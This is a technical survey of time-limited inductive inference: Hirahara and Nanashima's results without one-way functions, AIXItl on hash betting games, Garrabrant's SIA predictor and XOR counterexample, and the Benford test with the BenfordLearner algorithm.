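Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, without one-way functions, a fast randomised algorithm can do this for every string that is not "computationally deep". (They have to exclude even functions that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths.) The depth of x is

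−log₂ Q(x) − K(x),

or roughly how many more bits it takes to describe x with the time limit than without it. A typical pseudorandom string is not deep if t is large enough to run its generator, because a seed and a short program already describe it quickly. A string is deep if every short description of it takes too long to run. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with depth, but a fast generator rarely produces a deep string. The chance of a depth above k bits is at most about t × 2^(−k).

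The algorithm relies on the dominance guarantee to predict an unknown source. If the generator's program has d bits, the average excess loss of Q over m observations is at most of order d/m. Predicting within ε of the true probabilities in all but a fraction δ of rounds takes a number of observations of order d/(δε²). For a 500-bit program with ε = δ = 0.1, this is 500,000 times a constant.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* restates a theorem that already implied an agent could bet correctly in Taylor's game if there were no one-way functions. But that version allows the extrapolation algorithm to be designed for one particular generator, which the agent doesn't know at the start. With the 2023 result, the agent would not need to know the generator, because it could learn from the history how to draw suitable values of s2.

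An agent also needs a rule for turning these draws into an action. Hirahara and Nanashima consider predicting a bit that is 1 with probability 2/3. An algorithm that draws a single continuation and repeats it is right only 5/9 of the time, because it predicts 0 in a third of cases. If it draws many continuations and takes the majority, it is right about 2/3 of the time, which is the best possible. More generally, they prove that an agent gets close to the lowest expected loss by choosing the action with the lowest average loss over many draws. This holds for any bounded loss that depends on the agent's action and the next observation.

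According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), if one-way functions do exist, no fast algorithm can learn to predict every fast generator, even if it is given polynomially many observations and allowed errors of a constant size. The paper derives a similar limit for quantum algorithms from a more general quantum assumption.

Nobody has ruled out a world in which one-way functions do not exist but many problems with easily checked solutions are still hard on typical inputs. Impagliazzo named this world Pessiland because it would have neither secure cryptography nor general methods for solving such problems. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that it would be a "wonderland for machine learning".

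The 2023 algorithm slows down if the generator contains hidden data that are computationally deep. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives an algorithm that works for every generator of a given length and running time, but this guarantee requires the stronger assumption that a fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any string.

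The 2025 paper also describes a fast algorithm that requires no unproven assumption. It predicts the next bit to any fixed accuracy, at all but a small share of positions, whenever some fast algorithm can do so. The paper proves that such predictions are possible exactly when fast programs can encode the sequence block by block, each block given the earlier ones, in little more than its entropy. The hash betting game does not meet this condition if h is one-way. In round 100, s1 and s2 together have 200 bits, and a predictor that guesses s2 has an excess of 89.5 bits, or about 45%. Searching for the last few bits makes less and less difference as the strings grow.

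Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) acknowledge in their survey of this research, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, that learning from all fast generators is intractable if cryptographic conjectures hold. They expect many of the techniques to carry over to narrower learning problems, which are more likely to have fast solutions. For an agent, this would mean using a pool of generators simple enough to condition on, which would have to exclude Taylor's game.

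### AIXItl

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) places the time limit on the agent's policies, the programs that choose its actions. Hutter's agent, AIXItl, still judges these policies by the expected reward that AIXI would calculate with the unlimited universal prior. Nobody can compute that value, so AIXItl relies on lower bounds it can prove.

1. Consider every policy of at most l bits. Besides choosing an action, each policy states a value for its expected reward.
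2. Search through proofs up to a fixed length, and keep only the policies that provably never overstate their value.
3. At every decision, run each remaining policy for at most t steps and follow the one that states the highest value.

Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 10^36 steps. Hutter argues that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits, but this comparison counts only a policy's provable value, so a policy gets no credit for a high reward that cannot be proved.

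The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* tests this with a game much like Taylor's. The agent sees a 512-bit string and presses a button marked 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string whose SHA-512 hash is the first string. Pressing 1 always earns a dollar, regardless of the strings.

After many rounds, the obvious hypothesis is that the first string is always a hash. But at most one 512-bit string in 2^256 is the hash of a 256-bit string, and the agent cannot prove that the latest string is one, so it cannot count this hypothesis towards the value of pressing 1. It can still count hypotheses that treat the present round as an exception in which the string is random. Some of these also reverse the reward in this round. According to the post, if the programming language happens to favour them, the agent may press 0 forever, since each new round is again an exception.

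A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so AIXItl should do as well as it would with random noise. The reply was that a string known not to be a hash would signal that the game had changed, and AIXItl treats a missing proof the same way. The objection has some force, because reversing the reward takes an extra instruction, so in most programming languages the agent would probably still press 1.

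Taylor's game is a harder test, because random strings are a normal part of it and action 1 almost never earns a reward when s1 is random. Hutter's paper predates the game, so the following is an inference from his definition. Suppose the game's generator has nearly all the weight, and measure values in units of 2^(−i), the probability that the generator prints a particular s1.

| What the agent can prove about h | Provable value of action 0 | Provable value of action 1 | Action |
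|---|---|---|---|
| No two strings have the same hash | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Nothing about whether s1 is a hash | 0.05 | Almost 0 | 0 |

In the first case, every i-bit string is the hash of exactly one i-bit string. The agent can prove that a matching string exists without finding it. A short policy can therefore output a value of 0.9 for action 1, and AIXItl will follow it. Such proofs exist for some functions that cryptographers believe to be one-way, such as certain forms of exponentiation modulo a prime.

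In the second case, the agent can count only the branch of the generator in which s1 is random. This branch has a weight of 0.1, and action 0 yields 0.5 in it, so it contributes 0.05 to the value of action 0. Knowing that nine out of ten earlier strings were hashes doesn't help, because the proof must hold for the particular s1 on display. A hypothesis that treats the present round as a plain bet with a 90% chance of success would have to specify the round and the exception. If that took 30 bits, the hypothesis would add less than a billionth to the value of action 1.

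A large t can delay this failure. If a policy has 10^12 steps and each hash takes 1,500, it can try every possible s2 up to round 29 and prove whether a match exists. After round 29, AIXItl takes action 0 and earns 0.5 per round, unless it can prove more about the hash. A policy that always takes action 1 would earn 0.9 per round, and its program is only a few bits long.

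## A predictor that stays consistent with its own earlier guesses

Taylor's agent goes wrong because it plans with forecasts of s2, although no fast predictor could make much better ones. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at UCLA and MIRI, described a failure that involves no actions. A time-limited version of Solomonoff induction ends up giving certain bits a probability of 4/9 or 5/9, even though a short, fast program would give them the correct probability of 1/3.

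Garrabrant's predictor forecasts the output of a slow deterministic program E, which he calls the environment. The predictor learns a bit only when it has had time to compute that bit, so it may have to forecast bit 1,000 when it knows only the first two or three. This is the one difference from the earlier settings, where a bounded inductor sees each bit before it predicts the next.

### Sampling programs until one passes

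Garrabrant described the algorithm in June 2015 in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts. He called it SIA, for "Solomonoff induction inspired approach". It forecasts bit N as follows.

1. Run E as far as the time budget allows. Call the number of bits obtained n.
2. Draw a random program M, which may toss coins. A program of L bits comes up with probability proportional to 2^(−3L). Also draw a whole number g with probability 2^(−g), and allow M up to g × R(i) steps at position i, where R is a fixed time limit.
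3. Ask M for bits 1 to n. If it gets any of them wrong, discard it and return to step 2.
4. Ask the surviving program for bit N and output its answer.

SIA keeps using the surviving program for later positions until E delivers another bit, then searches again. Its forecast is the probability, over all its random draws, that it outputs a 1.

This is Bayesian updating by trial and error. Leaving g aside, the chance that SIA ends up with a particular program is proportional to 2^(−3L) times the probability that the program gets all n known bits right. To keep the search affordable, SIA runs E for another step only if

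4^n × R(N) × log R(N) × N < T(N),

where T(N) is a limit on the total time. The factor 4^n leaves plenty of room, since even a program that tossed a fair coin for every answer would pass once in 2^n attempts.

Garrabrant had a good reason to expect SIA to work. Suppose the bits at even positions look like tosses of a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, and some program answers them with a fair coin. Adding a rule to answer 1 with probability 1/3 at those positions reduces the program's loss by an average of 0.08 bits per even position. If the rule takes 40 bits of program text, it adds a penalty of 120 bits, because SIA counts length three times. The reduction in loss outweighs this penalty after about 1,470 even positions. This reasoning assumes that changing the answers at even positions does not affect how they fit with the answers elsewhere.

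### The XOR environment

In July Garrabrant gave an example in which that assumption fails. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute, and suppose that no faster algorithm can predict it better than a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/3. The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The environment shows

- E(2k) = f(2k) at even positions, and
- E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k) at odd positions.

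Programs may take N² steps at position N. At an even position, the best fast forecast is therefore 1/3. At an odd position, both bits in the XOR are out of reach, and the probability that exactly one of them is 1 is

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.

Position 10^k is even, so it shows f(10^k) and the correct forecast is again 1/3. But a program at that position can run for 100^k steps, and computing f(2k+1) takes only 2 × 4^k.

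| k | Steps allowed at position 2k+1 | Steps to compute f(2k+1) | Steps allowed at position 10^k | Steps to compute f(10^k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 128 | 1,000,000 | 2^1,000 |
| 5 | 121 | 2,048 | 10^10 | 2^100,000 |
| 10 | 441 | 2,097,152 | 10^20 | 2^(10^10) |

Garrabrant set the limit on SIA's total time at T(N) = N³, which is slightly too low. With R(N) = N², SIA's condition for running E reduces to 4^n × log(N²) < 1. This fails from N = 2 onwards, so SIA would learn practically nothing. A limit of N⁴ solves the problem and changes nothing else in the example.

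### Why the forecast comes out wrong

When a program reaches position 10^k, it can compute f(2k+1). If f(2k+1) is 0, the bit at position 2k+1 equals f(10^k), and if it is 1, the two are opposites. The program still can't compute the bit at position 2k+1, because that requires f(10^k), but it may be able to work out its own earlier answer for that position.

If that old answer was wrong, SIA will discard the program as soon as E delivers the true bit, whatever the program answers now. The program therefore does no worse by assuming that the old answer was right. It should copy that answer if f(2k+1) is 0 and reverse it if f(2k+1) is 1.

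Two programs, Fresh and Match, both answer 1 at position 2k+1 with probability 4/9. At position 10^k, Fresh answers 1 with probability 1/3 regardless of its earlier answer, while Match copies or reverses its earlier answer.

| f(2k+1) | f(10^k) | How often this happens | Chance that Fresh gets both answers right | Chance that Match gets both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.370 | 0.556 |
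| 0 | 1 | 2/9 | 0.148 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/9 | 0.296 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.185 | 0.556 |

Match is three times as likely as Fresh to survive both questions if f(10^k) is 1, and one and a half times as likely if it is 0. Match therefore gains an average advantage of 0.92 bits per value of k. After 100 values, Match is about 2^92 times as likely as Fresh to have survived, so nearly all the programs SIA finds will behave like Match.

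At position 10^k, however, Match answers 1 with probability 4/9 when f(2k+1) is 0 and 5/9 when f(2k+1) is 1. On average, Match answers 1 with probability 0.48, so both the individual probabilities and the average are higher than the correct 1/3.

| Forecast at position 10^k | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.918 bits |
| 4/9, when f(2k+1) = 0 | 0.955 bits |
| 5/9, when f(2k+1) = 1 | 1.063 bits |

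Since f(2k+1) is 0 two thirds of the time, SIA loses 0.991 bits on average, 0.07 bits more than the simple forecast of 1/3. Always forecasting 1/2, which requires no knowledge of the coin, would lose 1 bit, so SIA misses almost 90% of the possible gain from knowing the coin's bias.

The affected positions, the powers of ten, are so rare that the failure has little effect on a guarantee about total loss. There are only six in the first million positions, and together they add less than half a bit. The failure matters because the powers of ten are a very easy pattern to recognise, yet the forecasts at those positions never converge to the right value.

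### Selecting programs for joint success

Someone reasoning correctly who discovered that f(2k+1) is 0 would lower the probability of a 1 at position 2k+1 from 4/9 to 1/3. Copying would then give the right forecast for position 10^k as well. If f(2k+1) turned out to be 1, the probability would rise to 2/3, and reversing would again give 1/3. But a program in SIA has already given its answer for the earlier position, with far less computing time, and cannot change it. The programs that survive are those that adjust their later answer to be consistent with the earlier one.

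Garrabrant argues that SIA selects programs for getting all their answers right together. At position 10^k, a program is therefore judged by how likely it is to be right given that it was right everywhere else. Adding a rule that answers 1 with probability 1/3 improves Match's forecasts at even positions when they are judged separately, but it also breaks their link with the earlier answers, which makes the program less likely to survive.

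A program can also store its guess about position 2k+1 in its text, much as programs in the uncapped mixture stored values of s2 in the hash betting game. Storing the guess makes the program about one bit longer but avoids the 1.9 bits that Fresh loses on the two questions. But SIA has not yet seen the bit at position 2k+1 when it reaches position 10^k, so it cannot tell which guesses are right.

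The argument has a gap when a program has to store its guesses. If a program uses the same coin tosses at every position, it can rerun its earlier calculation to find out what it answered, and Match works as described. If it gets new tosses each time, it has to store its guesses in its own text. SIA lowers a program's weight by three bits for each bit of text, so a stored guess loses about three bits and saves only 1.9, and Match would not take over. The example would need the usual weight of 2^(−L), which Garrabrant thought would probably work just as well in SIA.

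A commenter on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* argued that storing guesses is worthwhile even though it takes more computing resources, because one remembered fact can help with many later questions. That may be true of a sequence that covers all of mathematics, but in the XOR environment each guess helps with only two later questions.

### How the first counterexample was repaired

Garrabrant's June post had used a different example, from the Benford test. This test checks whether a predictor assigns a probability of about 0.301 to the first digit being 1 when a number is too large to compute. Let A be an extremely fast-growing function. One question in the sequence is whether A(n) begins with a 1, and a much later one is whether A(A(n)) does. A third question, t_n, is whether these two have the same answer. The correct probability for t_n is 0.301² + 0.699², or 0.579. By the time SIA reaches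 the question about A(A(n)), it may have computed the first digit of A(n), and the surviving programs would then output an answer consistent with their answer to t_n.

A commenter pointed out that this doesn't go wrong as stated, because the sequence also includes a direct question about A(n). To see why this matters, suppose the XOR environment had an extra question about f(2k+1) itself. A program could then guess f(2k+1) and f(10^k) in advance, each with probability 1/3 of a 1, and base all three answers on these two guesses. It would lose 1.84 bits on the three questions together, and no fast program can do better. Its forecasts would be 1/3 for each of the two bits and 4/9 for their XOR, all correct. If the program had guessed f(2k+1) wrongly, SIA would discard it on checking that bit.

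In one reply, Garrabrant maintained that SIA would still have to get either the Benford questions or the t_n questions wrong, but the three-question calculation suggests otherwise. In another reply, he accepted that a program could coordinate its guesses in this way, and he fixed the example by removing the direct question about A(n). SIA then never checks a program's internal guess about A(n). In the XOR version, coordinating the guesses still loses 1.84 bits, while Match loses only 0.99 bits on the two remaining questions.

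The commenter agreed that the repaired example works. When A(n) begins with a 1, SIA's forecast for A(A(n)) tends to 0.579, and otherwise it tends to 0.421. The comment gives the average of these as 0.301, but it is about 0.47. The XOR environment already includes the repair, since f(2k+1) never appears there on its own.

Garrabrant wrote that he could not prove that SIA fails when E lists the truth of all provable and disprovable sentences, which was the case he cared about. His argument, which is not a proof, covers only sequences restricted to the problematic questions. He saw no reason why adding other questions would help, but adding the direct question about A(n) does help. He also conjectured that every method that scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them by length and score fails the Benford test. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Asymptotic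 Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that a different algorithm passes a general form of the test.

Even his more modest claim, that SIA passes a weaker version of the test, rested on a proof he had not written up. Another commenter worried that a different bad program might lead at each stage, so that the good one never does. Garrabrant's answer explains why SIA counts length three times. Suppose that longer and longer programs kept overtaking the good one. A program of L bits would have to be about 2^(3L) times as likely as the good program to get the known bits right to overcome its length penalty. A single program could pick one of these programs at random, choosing each L-bit program with probability about 2^(−L), and run it. That program would beat the good one by a factor of about 2^(2L), which grows without limit. But the example assumes that no fast program can beat the correct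 odds by that much.

### Making all the guesses again

In August 2015, Garrabrant proposed a fix called iterated resource-bounded Solomonoff induction, which came out of conversations with Benja Fallenstein at MIRI. The algorithm writes a new draft of the whole sequence every time it forecasts a bit, instead of holding a program to its old answers.

1. Run E for n steps and record the bits it outputs.
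2. For each position i from 1 to n, draw random programs until one passes a test. The program must predict every known bit j from the true bits before it, within 2^(n+j−i) steps.
3. Give that program the draft so far and 2^n steps, and add its answer to the draft as bit i.
4. Once the draft has n bits, output the last one.

This takes on the order of n × 2^n steps if E is slow enough. Garrabrant reasoned that SIA gives good probabilities for a bit conditional on the earlier ones, but goes wrong by applying those probabilities to guesses made with less time. The new algorithm gives the programs the same 2^n steps for every bit of the draft.

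The XOR environment with n = 10^k shows how this should help. Suppose f(n) takes 4^n steps, so that f(10^k) still cannot be computed in time. The program that fills in position 2k+1 now has time to compute f(2k+1). Ideally it would answer 1 with probability 1/3 if f(2k+1) is 0 and 2/3 if it is 1. The program for position 10^k then copies or reverses that answer, and in both cases it outputs 1 with probability 1/3.

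But the test in step 2 doesn't guarantee that the first of these programs will behave so well. E needed at most n steps to output all the known bits. At position 2k+1, the test allows far more than n steps for each of them, so a program can pass by running E. Passing then doesn't show what the program will do when E takes too long, as it does at position 2k+1. If a program fails to answer, the algorithm records a 0. The program for position 10^k would use this 0 as the true XOR and predict that f(10^k) equals f(2k+1), which is no better than a guess.

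Garrabrant warned that he had no positive results about the algorithm. He suspected that it handled simple cases like the XOR environment correctly, but thought it might need further adjustments, such as a stronger preference for short programs. That preference would not stop programs from passing the test by running E.

### When the answers arrive late

In October 2015 Garrabrant started a second series with *Bounded Solomonoff Induction Three Difficulty Settings*, which traces much of the difficulty to the delay. In the easiest setting, the predictor can compute all earlier bits before it forecasts the next one, and Garrabrant considered this case almost solved. The problem becomes much harder when the delay is longer, as in the XOR environment. He reported that one of the most valuable properties attainable in the easy setting is provably impossible there.

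Garrabrant's method for the easy setting, in *Subsequence Induction (draft)*, lets programs abstain. If a program gives no forecast for a bit, the method scores it as if it had given the same probability as the whole mixture, so its weight relative to the mixture doesn't change. If a program answers only at powers of ten, only those answers affect its relative weight. On those bits, the product of the probabilities the mixture gives to the correct answers is at least a constant fraction of the same product for the program. A commenter identified this as the standard method for "sleeping experts" in online learning. Garrabrant said that all his attempts to extend it beyond the easy setting had failed. The XOR environment would not be a problem in the easy setting, because the predictor would know the bit at position 2k+1 and could combine it with f(2k+1) to get f(10^k) exactly.

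Long delays can make total scores misleading even if each program outputs probabilities and does not adjust them to match its earlier answers. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives an example with fair coins. Forecasters make one forecast about the first coin, ten about the second, a hundred about the third and so on, and they must make all their forecasts about a coin before they see how it landed. The right forecast is always 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who is always certain of heads has an error of 0 or 1. The latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all forecasts so far, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average error falls below 0.1. A predictor that weights forecasters by their total score will keep switching between favoring the gambler and favoring the forecaster who always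 says 1/2.

The EvOp algorithm compares two forecasters only on a chain of questions, each posed after the answer to the previous one is known. The gambler then gets only about one forecast per coin, so it can't recover all its losses with a single lucky toss. On such a chain of powers of ten in the XOR environment, a forecast of 1/3 would have an average squared error 0.025 lower than forecasts of 4/9 and 5/9, so the forecaster that gives 1/3 would eventually win.

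Garrabrant and colleagues prove that EvOp converges to the right forecasts on any subsequence for which some forecaster in its pool gives them. Convergence can take extremely long, because the chains become very sparse as the delays grow. The theorem also assumes an environment that really is random, whereas the XOR environment only looks random to fast programs. Extending the result requires defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to a limited class of forecasters, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not yet have a satisfactory definition.

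## Estimating answers that cannot be computed in time

Garrabrant studied questions about fixed computations, so each question already has a definite answer. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even for someone who accepts the axioms but hasn't yet worked out what follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. A forecaster with limited time needs another standard, such as frequency. If 25% of the questions of some kind have had the answer yes, and no quick calculation distinguishes this question from the others, then 0.25 is a reasonable forecast.

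### The Benford test

According to Benford's law, the digit d comes first in many collections of numbers with a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for the digit 1. Mathematicians have proved this for the powers of 3, and six of the first 20 begin with a 1. The law holds here for the digit 1 because 3^k begins with a 1 whenever the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below 0.301, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

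Some powers of 3 are far too large to compute. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their paper on the Benford test that nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. They argue that someone who had to quickly give a probability that the digit is 1 should treat the number like any other power of 3 and answer 0.301.

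The test extends this to any number of arrows. All mathematical sentences are numbered, and a forecaster assigns a probability to sentence N in not much more than T(N) steps, where T is a fixed time limit. The forecaster passes if its probability that the number with n arrows begins with a 1 converges to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

This target assumes that the numbers in the sequence follow Benford's law, and that no fast method can pick out a subset of them that begins with a 1 more or less often than the rest. Nobody has proved either part. Garrabrant and colleagues don't think the choice of sequence matters much, since any sequence that grows fast enough and obeys Benford's law would work. In the comments on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant invited anyone who doubted the assumption to substitute a sequence they believed to be pseudorandom.

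His original version of the test used the Ackermann numbers, another fast-growing sequence, which contains a subset of the kind the assumption has to exclude. Whenever n is a power of 10, the n-th Ackermann number is also a power of 10, so it begins with a 1. A forecaster therefore had to give probabilities near 1 for n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and near 0.301 for other large n.

A program that always prints 0.301 passes the newer version of the test without learning anything, but the aim was a general method that finds the right group of questions and its frequency by itself.

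### Irreducible patterns

To say when a frequency is the right forecast, Garrabrant and colleagues define an irreducible pattern. Let S be an infinite set of sentences, each of which the standard axioms of set theory either prove or disprove. A program must be able to recognise the members of S within the time limit. Now let W be any other program within that limit, and use it to select some of the sentences in S. Write K(W) for its length in bits, and r(m, W) for the share of provable sentences among the first m that it selects. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that

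|r(m, W) − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

for every such W and every m from 3 upwards for which W selects at least m sentences.

If c is 1, the frequency among the sentences that a 20-bit program selects may differ from p by up to 0.30 for 10,000 sentences, but by only 0.032 for a million. Suppose that half of the numbers with an even number of arrows began with a 1. A short program can select all the numbers with an even number of arrows, and their frequency of 0.5 would eventually break the condition for p = 0.301, however large c is. The condition allows a larger difference for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will match the answers by luck.

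The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads can stray from its expected value in a long run of coin tosses. If tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p determined which sentences in S were provable, S would almost surely be an irreducible pattern. A bound that shrank any faster with m would exclude even patterns generated by such tosses.

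Kosoy translated the idea into the theory of optimal estimators in *optimal predictor schemes pass a benford test*. She considers all questions of a given size instead of a single sequence, and proves that a problem is irreducible with probability p exactly when the constant p is an optimal estimate. Suppose a fast test selects a tenth of the questions, and 40% of these are true instead of the expected 30%. Raising the estimate on them from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower the average squared error by 0.001, so the constant 0.3 would not be optimal. Every optimal estimator therefore stays close to p on average over an irreducible problem. But it can still be far from p on rare questions, and the Benford sentences are a tiny fraction of all strings of the same length.

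### How BenfordLearner chooses a reference class

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, BenfordLearner, must converge to p on every irreducible pattern without being given a list of those patterns. To forecast sentence N, it considers the probabilities P = 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. It also lists all programs of fewer than log N bits that accept N within T(N) steps. Each program picks out a set of sentences that includes N, and the algorithm uses that set both as a possible reference class, X, and as a possible challenge to the forecast, Y. It then does the following for every combination of P, X and Y.

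1. Go through the sentences from 1 to N, considering only those that both X and Y accept.
2. Spend up to T(N) steps on each, looking for a proof or a disproof. Stop at the first sentence that remains undecided.
3. Let Q be the number of sentences decided and F the share of them that are provable. Calculate the score

   B = max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) ).

For each P and each challenge Y, the algorithm keeps the lowest score that any X achieves. The penalty of P is the highest of these scores over all challenges, and the algorithm returns the P with the lowest penalty. A forecast therefore gets a low penalty if, for every short challenge, some short reference class gives a frequency close to the forecast.

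Suppose there are only two programs, Broad and Narrow. Broad is 4 bits long and accepts a large set of sentences, half of them provable. Narrow is 12 bits long and accepts one in a hundred of those sentences, and 30% of the ones it accepts are provable. Both programs accept sentence N.

| Decided sentences in Narrow | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.3 | Forecast returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.3 | 12 | 0.49 |
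| 4 million | 20.2 | 12 | 0.26 |
| 400 million | 193 | 12 | 0.296 |

The forecast 0.3 always has a penalty of 12, because answering the challenge from Broad requires Narrow as its reference class, and Narrow is 12 bits long. The forecast 0.5 is penalized when Narrow is used as the challenge, and its penalty grows as the answers accumulate. With a million answers the evidence is too weak to justify the longer program, but with four million it is strong enough. The algorithm then returns 0.26, because all forecasts between 0.26 and 0.34 have the same penalty of 12 and it keeps the lowest forecast. This range narrows as more answers arrive.

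The proof of convergence follows the same lines. Let Z be a program that recognises an irreducible pattern S with probability p.

- If the forecast is p, use Z as the reference class. Whatever the challenge, the sentences that both programs accept are a fast selection from S, so their frequency must be close to p. The penalty never exceeds a fixed constant (K(Z) + c, apart from rounding).
- If the forecast stays more than some distance ε from p, use Z as the challenge. Whatever the reference class, the decided sentences are again a fast selection from S with a frequency close to p. The score then grows at least like ε√Q / (K(Z)√(log log Q)), so it exceeds any constant in the end. Very long reference classes cannot help, because their length alone already exceeds the constant.

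This leaves finitely many short reference classes. Each eventually has enough answers, because every sentence in S has a proof or a disproof.

BenfordLearner takes on the order of T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps, which Garrabrant and colleagues concede is of no practical use. The theorem also does not specify how many sentences it takes before the forecasts are good. If T(N) is 2^N and there is no shortcut for finding first digits, the answer for 3↑↑↑3 is available only once N is a tower of more than seven trillion threes.

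### Sentences that nobody can decide

Counting only up to the first undecided sentence prevents a bias. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sentences are true, and disproofs tend to take longer to find than proofs. At some point, a forecaster may have proved all 300 true sentences but disproved only 350 of the 700 false ones. Then 46% of the decided sentences are true, compared with 30% of all the sentences.

However, one sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove stops the count permanently. A merely difficult sentence can be nearly as bad. The sentence about 3↑↑↑3 is short, so it comes early in any list ordered by length. If the reference class is all sentences about the first digits of powers of 3, the count stops at that sentence, even though a computer could easily decide millions of later ones.

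The forum post *benford test with gaps* addresses how to forecast when a pattern includes undecidable sentences. Suppose the sentences are, as far as any fast method can detect, provable with probability p, disprovable with probability q and undecidable otherwise. The post proposes that forecasts approach the interval from p to 1 − q. If p and q are both 1/3, any forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 is acceptable.

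The post proves that no algorithm can always give p/(p + q), the frequency among the decidable sentences, which is 1/2 in this example. For any forecaster M, the proof replaces the n-th sentence with "the n-th sentence is true, or M gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times".

- If M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, the new clause changes only finitely many sentences. The pattern still has equal thirds, so M should converge to 1/2. But then it would go below 3/5 infinitely often.
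- If M goes below 3/5 infinitely often, the new clause is true for every n, so all the sentences are provable. M should then converge to 1, which it doesn't.

The post gives 2/3 instead of 1 in the second case, as if the disprovable sentences stayed disprovable, but the contradiction is the same. This argument does not rule out the weaker demand, since a forecaster that always answered 0.65 would satisfy it. When the post appeared, its author knew of no algorithm that met even the weaker demand for all such patterns.

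### Prompt, late and missing answers

Garrabrant's three difficulty settings differ in when the answers become available to the predictor.

| Answers | What the predictor can rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It can compute every earlier answer before it forecasts the next | Ordinary prediction of a sequence, one bit at a time |
| Late | Every answer arrives eventually | Whether the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7 |
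| Missing | Some answers never arrive, and only forecasts of the others count | Whether the axioms prove or disprove a given sentence |

He cared most about missing answers, but expected most of the benefit to come from solving the problem for late ones. BenfordLearner was encouraging because he had designed it for late answers and it turned out to work with missing ones too.

According to Garrabrant, moving from prompt to late answers is hard mainly because it exposes the predictor to problems like Taylor's. Taylor's agent goes wrong by planning from a guess about s2. When answers arrive late, a forecast often depends on an earlier bit that is still unknown, which never happens with prompt answers. A predictor that fills these gaps with its own guesses then bases later forecasts on those guesses, as SIA does in the XOR environment.

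### Predictable bits in an unpredictable sequence

Even when answers arrive promptly, there is still the question of whether a predictor can learn a pattern that covers only some of the bits. The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction assumes that a computable distribution generates the entire sequence. But in some sequences, every even bit copies the bit before it while the odd bits follow no computable rule. A child would soon predict the even bits correctly. A more practical example is a program that learns to label images. The labels depend on the images in a simple way, but nothing simple determines which image comes next.

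*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that Solomonoff induction learns patterns without randomness even when they determine only some of the bits. Let f be a computable rule that, for any history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often and is right every time it predicts, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions f predicts, whatever the other bits are.

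The result requires a correction to the universal prior M that usually makes no difference. Some programs print x and then nothing, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). The corrected version divides each by their sum. Without the correction, for some sequences with copied even bits, M keeps assigning substantial probability to the sequence ending, so the probability of the correct bit doesn't converge to 1. The correct bit still ends up more probable than the wrong one, because the correction doesn't change the ratio between them.

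The proof uses the programs that print the true history followed by a wrong bit. Since f detects the first mistake, one can cut off each program's output there and treat the program as a complete description of a finite string. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the share of M from such descriptions tends to 0 along any infinite sequence. The probability of the wrong bit therefore also tends to 0.

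This proof fails if f may abstain by running forever, and Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem then fails too. In the sequence that records which programs halt, for example, a rule can confirm each 1 by running the program until it stops, but it can never confirm a 0 this way. Lattimore and colleagues also leave open how fast the predictions converge and whether the result extends to selected bits that follow only a frequency, such as 0.301.

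If the odd bits are pseudorandom, a dominance argument limits how much a time-bounded inductor loses on the even bits that copy them. A fast predictor can give each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and copy it for the even bit, so it loses one bit per pair. If its program is 30 bits long, the inductor loses at most 30 bits more than this predictor once the program is in the inductor's pool. The inductor is also fast, so the chance that its loss on the odd bits is 20 or more bits below one bit each is only about one in a million. Its total loss on the even bits therefore almost never exceeds 50 bits.

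### Many forecasts about one coin

The repeated-coin example from the paper on unbounded delays shows what can go wrong when answers are late. There is one forecast about the first coin, and ten times as many about each new coin as about the one before. Suppose the first four coins land tails, heads, tails and heads. Half always forecasts 1/2, and Gambler is always certain of heads. The table gives their total squared errors, first counting every forecast and then counting only one per coin.

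| After coin | Half, all forecasts | Gambler, all forecasts | Half, one per coin | Gambler, one per coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tails) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 (heads) | 2.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 (tails) | 27.75 | 101 | 0.75 | 2 |
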